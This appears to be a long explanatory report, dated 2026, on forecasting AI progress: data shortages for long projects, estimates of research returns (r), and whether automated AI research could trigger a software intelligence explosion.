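An experiment could separate these factors by starting from one pretrained model and changing one factor at a time. Some copies would train on older tasks and others on newer ones, with the same compute. Others would receive different amounts of reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The researchers would then test every copy with several limits on answer length. Repeating this with a larger pretrained model would show whether the savings from post-training last as models grow.

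The index may also exaggerate progress on practical work, because it consists of benchmarks. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which then led the index. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Records of work that takes months

A shortage of data on how people carry out long projects could also slow progress. An AI system running a software project for six months has to keep track of earlier decisions, failed attempts, test results and comments from colleagues, which can easily exceed a million tokens. Public text contains the finished program or paper but seldom a complete record of how people produced it, which in Forethought's terms is a shortage of coverage.

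The case for a long delay also assumes that models can't learn to do long projects from shorter tasks and can't generate good records of work they can't yet do. Developers would then have to pay people to record their own projects, and the delay could last from a few years to several decades, depending on how many records training needs and how good they must be.

The cost depends almost entirely on how many recorded projects are needed. If each project takes six months of skilled work costing $75,000, then 10,000 projects would cost $750 million. A thousand people would need five years to complete them, while ten thousand would need six months. If 100 projects were enough, they would cost $7.5 million and 100 people could finish them in six months. A large developer could afford either, though it might struggle to find 10,000 qualified people, and each project would still take six months.

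Companies already hold years of private records, including code changes, bug reports and internal messages. These could reduce the need for new records, although they may be incomplete, confidential or hard to connect into a single history. AI agents in daily use also produce detailed records of their own work. A model may not need to read everything at once if it can search its files or keep summaries, but it still has to learn what to look for and what to keep.

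Reinforcement learning weakens the assumption that people must supply the training examples. If a project has 100 steps that must all succeed, a model that completes 95% of steps correctly finishes the project 0.6% of the time, and 16 attempts have only a 9% chance of including a success. If practice on shorter tasks raises its reliability to 99% per step, it finishes 37% of the time, and 16 attempts almost always include a success to learn from. The model could then produce its own examples of long projects, if there is a reliable way to grade its attempts.

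In real projects, a model may correct a mistake, or an early misjudgement may ruin all the later steps. Some attempts also take a long time however fast the model works, because they involve customers, laboratory experiments or large training runs. The data problem is therefore likely to be milder for software with good tests than for running a business or a scientific project.

The growth of time horizons up to 2025 is some evidence that models can generalize from short tasks to longer ones. Time horizons doubled every seven months for six years, which is about ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase. But developers publish little about the tasks they train on, so they may have been buying longer examples all along. A direct test would be to train a model only on tasks that take people up to a day and measure its success on tasks that take a week. If more practice on the short tasks kept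 improving results on the long ones, developers would need few recordings of long projects. If it only improved results on tasks of up to about a day, they would need new data each time they wanted to extend the time horizon.

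## Whether automated AI research could outrun limits on compute and data

If AI systems did AI research, better methods would also let the same chips run more AI researchers, which could then look for further improvements. A software intelligence explosion would occur if this feedback kept accelerating AI progress while the stock of hardware grew little.

Automating AI research does not guarantee that progress will accelerate, because the difficulty of finding new methods may grow faster than the supply of AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues quote a more confident prediction by the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

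### The condition for acceleration

With R for research input, the growth equation from the previous section is

g_A = θ·R^λ/A^b

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed amount of compute, K. Doubling the level of methods, A, then doubles the research that this compute can do, so R = A·K. Substituting this gives

g_A = θ·K^λ·A^(λ−b)

The growth rate rises with A if λ > b and falls if λ < b. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/b. Each doubling of cumulative research input improves methods by a factor of 2^r.

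The table shows what this means if λ is 1 and the first doubling of A takes four months.

| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | half a month | 17 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.75 | 32 months | 140 months |

If r is 1.5, the equation implies infinitely many doublings within 20 months, which is impossible. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* explains that accelerating growth is always one part of an S-curve and ends when the system nears a physical or other limit.

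The derivation also assumes that experiments never hold the AI researchers back. If they do, the ceiling on research speed discussed earlier applies.

### Estimates of r

In steady growth, as shown earlier, r is the growth rate of methods divided by the growth rate of research input. Eth and Davidson (2025) use this kind of evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* to argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli compares their range with his own estimate and results from Davidson and Houlden (2025), Erdil and colleagues (2024), and Ho and Whitfill (2025).

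| Source | Evidence from | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

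Most of these ranges include values above and below 1. The uncertainty comes partly from the rate of algorithmic progress and partly from what counts as research input. Tadepalli counts only staff, which grew about 2.36-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues assume threefold annual growth for staff and experiment compute together. If compute is the only input, as in the time-horizon forecast described earlier, a typical growth rate is fourfold a year. The next table gives r for each combination.

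| Yearly improvement in methods | Input grows 2.36-fold | Input grows threefold | Input grows fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.07 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 3 times | 1.28 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 10 times | 2.68 | 2.10 | 1.66 |

Anson Ho's overview for Epoch AI points out that earlier estimates of r assumed methods improved threefold a year, but he now thinks the rate is about tenfold. He expects the correction to raise r several-fold. By this formula, r rises 2.1-fold, which is still enough to bring it above 1 for every combination in the table.

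The correction is valid only if growth in methods and growth in inputs are measured over the same period. Ho is unsure how fast methods improved before the recent expansion of post-training. If progress then sped up because companies put more into research, dividing the new rate by the earlier growth rate of inputs makes r too high. Tadepalli's own estimate has a similar mismatch, since his staff figures start in late 2022 and his main efficiency figures start in April 2024.

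### Gains that need larger training runs

All these estimates come from years when training compute was growing quickly. In a software intelligence explosion, training compute would grow slowly, so methods that save more compute in larger runs would contribute less.

Tom Davidson suggests in his September 2026 essay for Forethought that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve r, so an r of 1.5 would become 0.75, and the ten doublings in the first table would take more than eleven years instead of 17 months. Davidson accepts that this could prevent a software intelligence explosion.

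The reduction could be larger than half. Tadepalli calculates from the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues that gains that did not depend on scale totalled only 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 9% a year. With his figure for staff growth, r would be about 0.1. That estimate is probably too low, because the experiments did not measure gains from better data.

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is min(A, T)·T, where T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising it further adds nothing until the developer has more compute.

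They add that past experience may make this limit look stricter than it is, because developers expected compute to keep growing and so had little incentive to look for methods that work best in small runs. If compute stopped growing, developers would have more reason to look for them. Academic researchers, who have less compute, already do so to some extent.

Ho is more doubtful. He thinks large gains at fixed compute are probably hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them. But he accepts that automated researchers might find gains that people have missed, and that better data, including better reinforcement-learning environments, might drive progress without larger runs.

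Ho considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before reviewing the evidence, and leans towards thinking that compute would prevent one. He still expects automated research to speed up progress, and sees about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold increase in efficiency in a year. His main reservation is that the evidence for gains that depend on scale comes largely from small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

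### Davidson's argument about data

Davidson divides future progress into three phases. AI first becomes as good as people at AI research, then improves its own methods inside data centres, and finally learns other jobs across the economy. He thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the first phase. There is plenty of code to learn from but little data that shows good research judgement, and practice on one part of AI research may not transfer well to others.

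He sees less of a problem once AI does the research. Better methods need less data for the same result, so progress in methods doesn't require ever more text. Automated researchers would also work in the setting where their skills matter. When one did badly at a research task, others could study its mistakes, write demonstrations and build practice environments.

Davidson expects data to become harder to improve once it is better than human work. Developers now filter out poor text, pay experts for demonstrations, and build tasks around software that people have already written. Beyond the level of the best human work, AI would have to make better examples itself, which might take a lot of thinking and therefore compute. Davidson doesn't expect this to stop progress, because writing a hard problem and checking an answer are easier than solving it.

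Automated researchers could also struggle to learn the methods they invent. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs, but a new method would have no such literature. Davidson expects the first automated researchers to need many more examples than people do, so they could match people on existing methods and then fall behind on ones they had just invented. A single write-up would not be enough, so AI would have to generate a large and varied set of examples. Davidson calls this extra work the "paradigm tax" and expects it to disappear once AI can learn a new method from little data.

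For the third phase, Davidson relies on the difference between a trained model and the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method can train networks to master either game. The transformer was developed for text and also works for images, sound and robot control. He therefore expects a data-efficient method found on digital tasks to work on real jobs too, particularly if AI companies test it on tasks unlike those they used to develop it.

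These examples show that a learning method can work in a new field, but the transformer and AlphaZero also needed a lot of data or play there. Davidson's argument requires the data efficiency to transfer too. Human learning is his best example, since the same brain can learn hunting or string theory from relatively little experience. The learning rules that Oh and colleagues discovered are more direct evidence, but only for games.

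Even an efficient learner would need some records of each job. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies might refuse to share such records with a developer that also serves their competitors, but Davidson expects many to agree if the resulting AI works only for them. He guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

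### An equal handicap at every stage

Davidson argues that these data problems would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because they make each step harder by roughly the same amount. Suppose that without them, successive doublings of A would take 4, 3.2 and 2.5 months. If they make each doubling take 50% longer, the times become 6, 4.8 and 3.8 months, and progress still accelerates. If they begin only at the third doubling, the times are 4, 3.2 and 3.8 months, so progress slows once and then accelerates again. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

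In the growth equation, a constant handicap lowers θ and leaves r unchanged, but a handicap that grows as methods improve raises b, which lowers r. For example, if each doubling of A makes the next one take 10% longer, b rises by log₂ 1.1, or 0.14. With λ at 1, an r of 1.5 falls to 1.24, and progress still accelerates. Tadepalli's central estimate of r falls from 1.07 to 0.93, and progress slows.

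Davidson's conclusion is therefore robust if r is well above 1, but not if it is close to 1. If r is 1.5, progress still accelerates as long as the handicap grows by less than 26% with each doubling. If r is 1.07, that limit falls to less than 5%.

The handicap could grow because work further beyond human ability may be harder to check. It could also shrink, as Davidson expects, when AI can master new methods from fewer examples. No one has measured either effect.

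The historical estimates of r also include gains that developers made by drawing on human work. In Patel and Han's experiments, newer data accounted for about two thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If AI-made data brought half the return of human data for the same growth in research effort, r would fall by about a third, and an initial value of 1.5 would become 1. Losing human data would then do lasting damage to acceleration instead of delaying it once.

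Developers already use data close to the level of human experts in some fields, which allows a partial test of this. Davidson notes that if progress in those fields has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

### Skills that nobody has recorded

Some people doubt that AI can become a complete AI researcher so quickly. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (July 2026) cites Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, who argues that AI research involves many skills people learn through experience, such as choosing promising experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computer clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies nobody has carried out.

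Reed imagines every employee of the chip maker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work. Even then, he expects that collecting enough data would take months, that the first attempt would fail, and that developers would need more time to learn how to use the recordings. These delays could add several years. He also thinks automated researchers would be worst at finding new paradigms.

Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI developers, says people skilled at attacking models are currently in short supply. They are needed to build environments that teach models to resist malicious instructions. He warns that building environments too quickly produces "slop", though he thinks this could change.

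The article cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's study of self-driving cars as evidence about work outside the data centre. AlphaZero mastered chess within hours through self-play, but self-driving cars have taken decades to develop because safety and other practical constraints limit how fast developers can test each version. Sceptics also argue that relying on synthetic data is circular, because a model must represent a messy setting accurately before it can generate realistic examples of it, and may need real examples to learn to do so.

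Reed's concerns apply mostly to the phase before AI matches human researchers, when Davidson also expects data to cause delays. A software intelligence explosion requires choosing good experiments but not making chips. Self-driving cars are stronger evidence against Davidson's estimate of a year for other work, at least where mistakes are dangerous. A more data-efficient learner would need fewer miles of driving, but developers would still have to show that it was safe.

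### Efficiency and capability as separate requirements

If some research tasks remain beyond AI, running more copies of it doesn't remove the need for people. Tadepalli's October 2026 model therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. He assumes tasks are gross complements, with σ at 0.61.

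A software intelligence explosion then requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, which means that each has its own version of r and both values must exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the people doing the remaining tasks become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the developer has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

For efficiency, the calculation is

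r_E = growth of efficiency/growth of research input = 0.92/0.86 = 1.07

For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. Counting only the 46% of time-horizon growth that he attributes to better methods and data, he obtains

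r_C = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93)/((1 − 0.61) × 0.86), or about 3.5

where 1.31 measures how quickly long tasks become rarer and 1.93 is the yearly growth rate of time horizons.

He then drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. When he divided the draws into fifths by the rate of efficiency progress, the share with an explosion ranged from zero in the slowest fifth to 85% in the fastest.

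The capability result supports the case for an explosion less strongly than 3.5 suggests. METR's tasks are software and research problems with measured completion times, whereas Reed is concerned about skills that are hard to learn for reasons other than how long a task takes. A task that takes an experienced researcher ten minutes may depend on judgement developed over years. If AI remained unable to do such tasks, longer time horizons would overstate how much research it could take over.

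The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. If half of the efficiency gains in Tadepalli's data needed larger training runs, r_E would be about 0.54, and improvement in methods could not keep accelerating, no matter how quickly capability improved.

### The strength of the feedback in 2026

People still do much of AI research, so a 1% improvement in methods may for now raise research input by less than 1%. If it raises research input by f%, the condition for acceleration becomes r·f > 1. Full automation in the derivation above corresponds to f = 1.

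Cunningham and colleagues estimate f from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across models, a 1% increase in effective compute raises the index by about 0.065 points, so a one-point gain takes about 15% more effective compute. With r at 1, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point also made research about 15% more productive.

For comparison, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. They assume Claude gave almost no benefit in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the latest model. The index rose 16 points between that model and Claude Opus 4.8, so a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which makes f about 0.56. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration but seem to be strengthening.

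The conclusion depends heavily on r. If methods improve tenfold a year and research input threefold, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so a gain of 9% would be enough. If half of all progress needs larger training runs and r is 0.5, the threshold rises to 31%. Cunningham and colleagues also say the survey result is very likely too high. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4% per point.

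Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's nine authors, call this calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Progress could also speed up briefly and then level off. Suppose training has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates all the compute that part uses, training becomes only twice as efficient. Gains levelled off similarly when METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their gains had roughly stopped by the time they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. Beyond that point, spending on human work brought better returns.

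Developers have begun to publish their own measurements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI but has not reached full automation. Cunningham and colleagues cite its finding that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Progress has not necessarily sped up by as much, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the constraint.

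In September, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Tadepalli explains that the company divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The actual speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, or smaller, because Claude's own work takes time and needs supervision.

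At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart described by Willison (2026). This spending reflects how much AI labour researchers use but doesn't measure what they discover with it. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose at a fairly steady rate up to June, but spending rose most steeply after that, so any effect of that increase on the pace of progress would appear only in later models.
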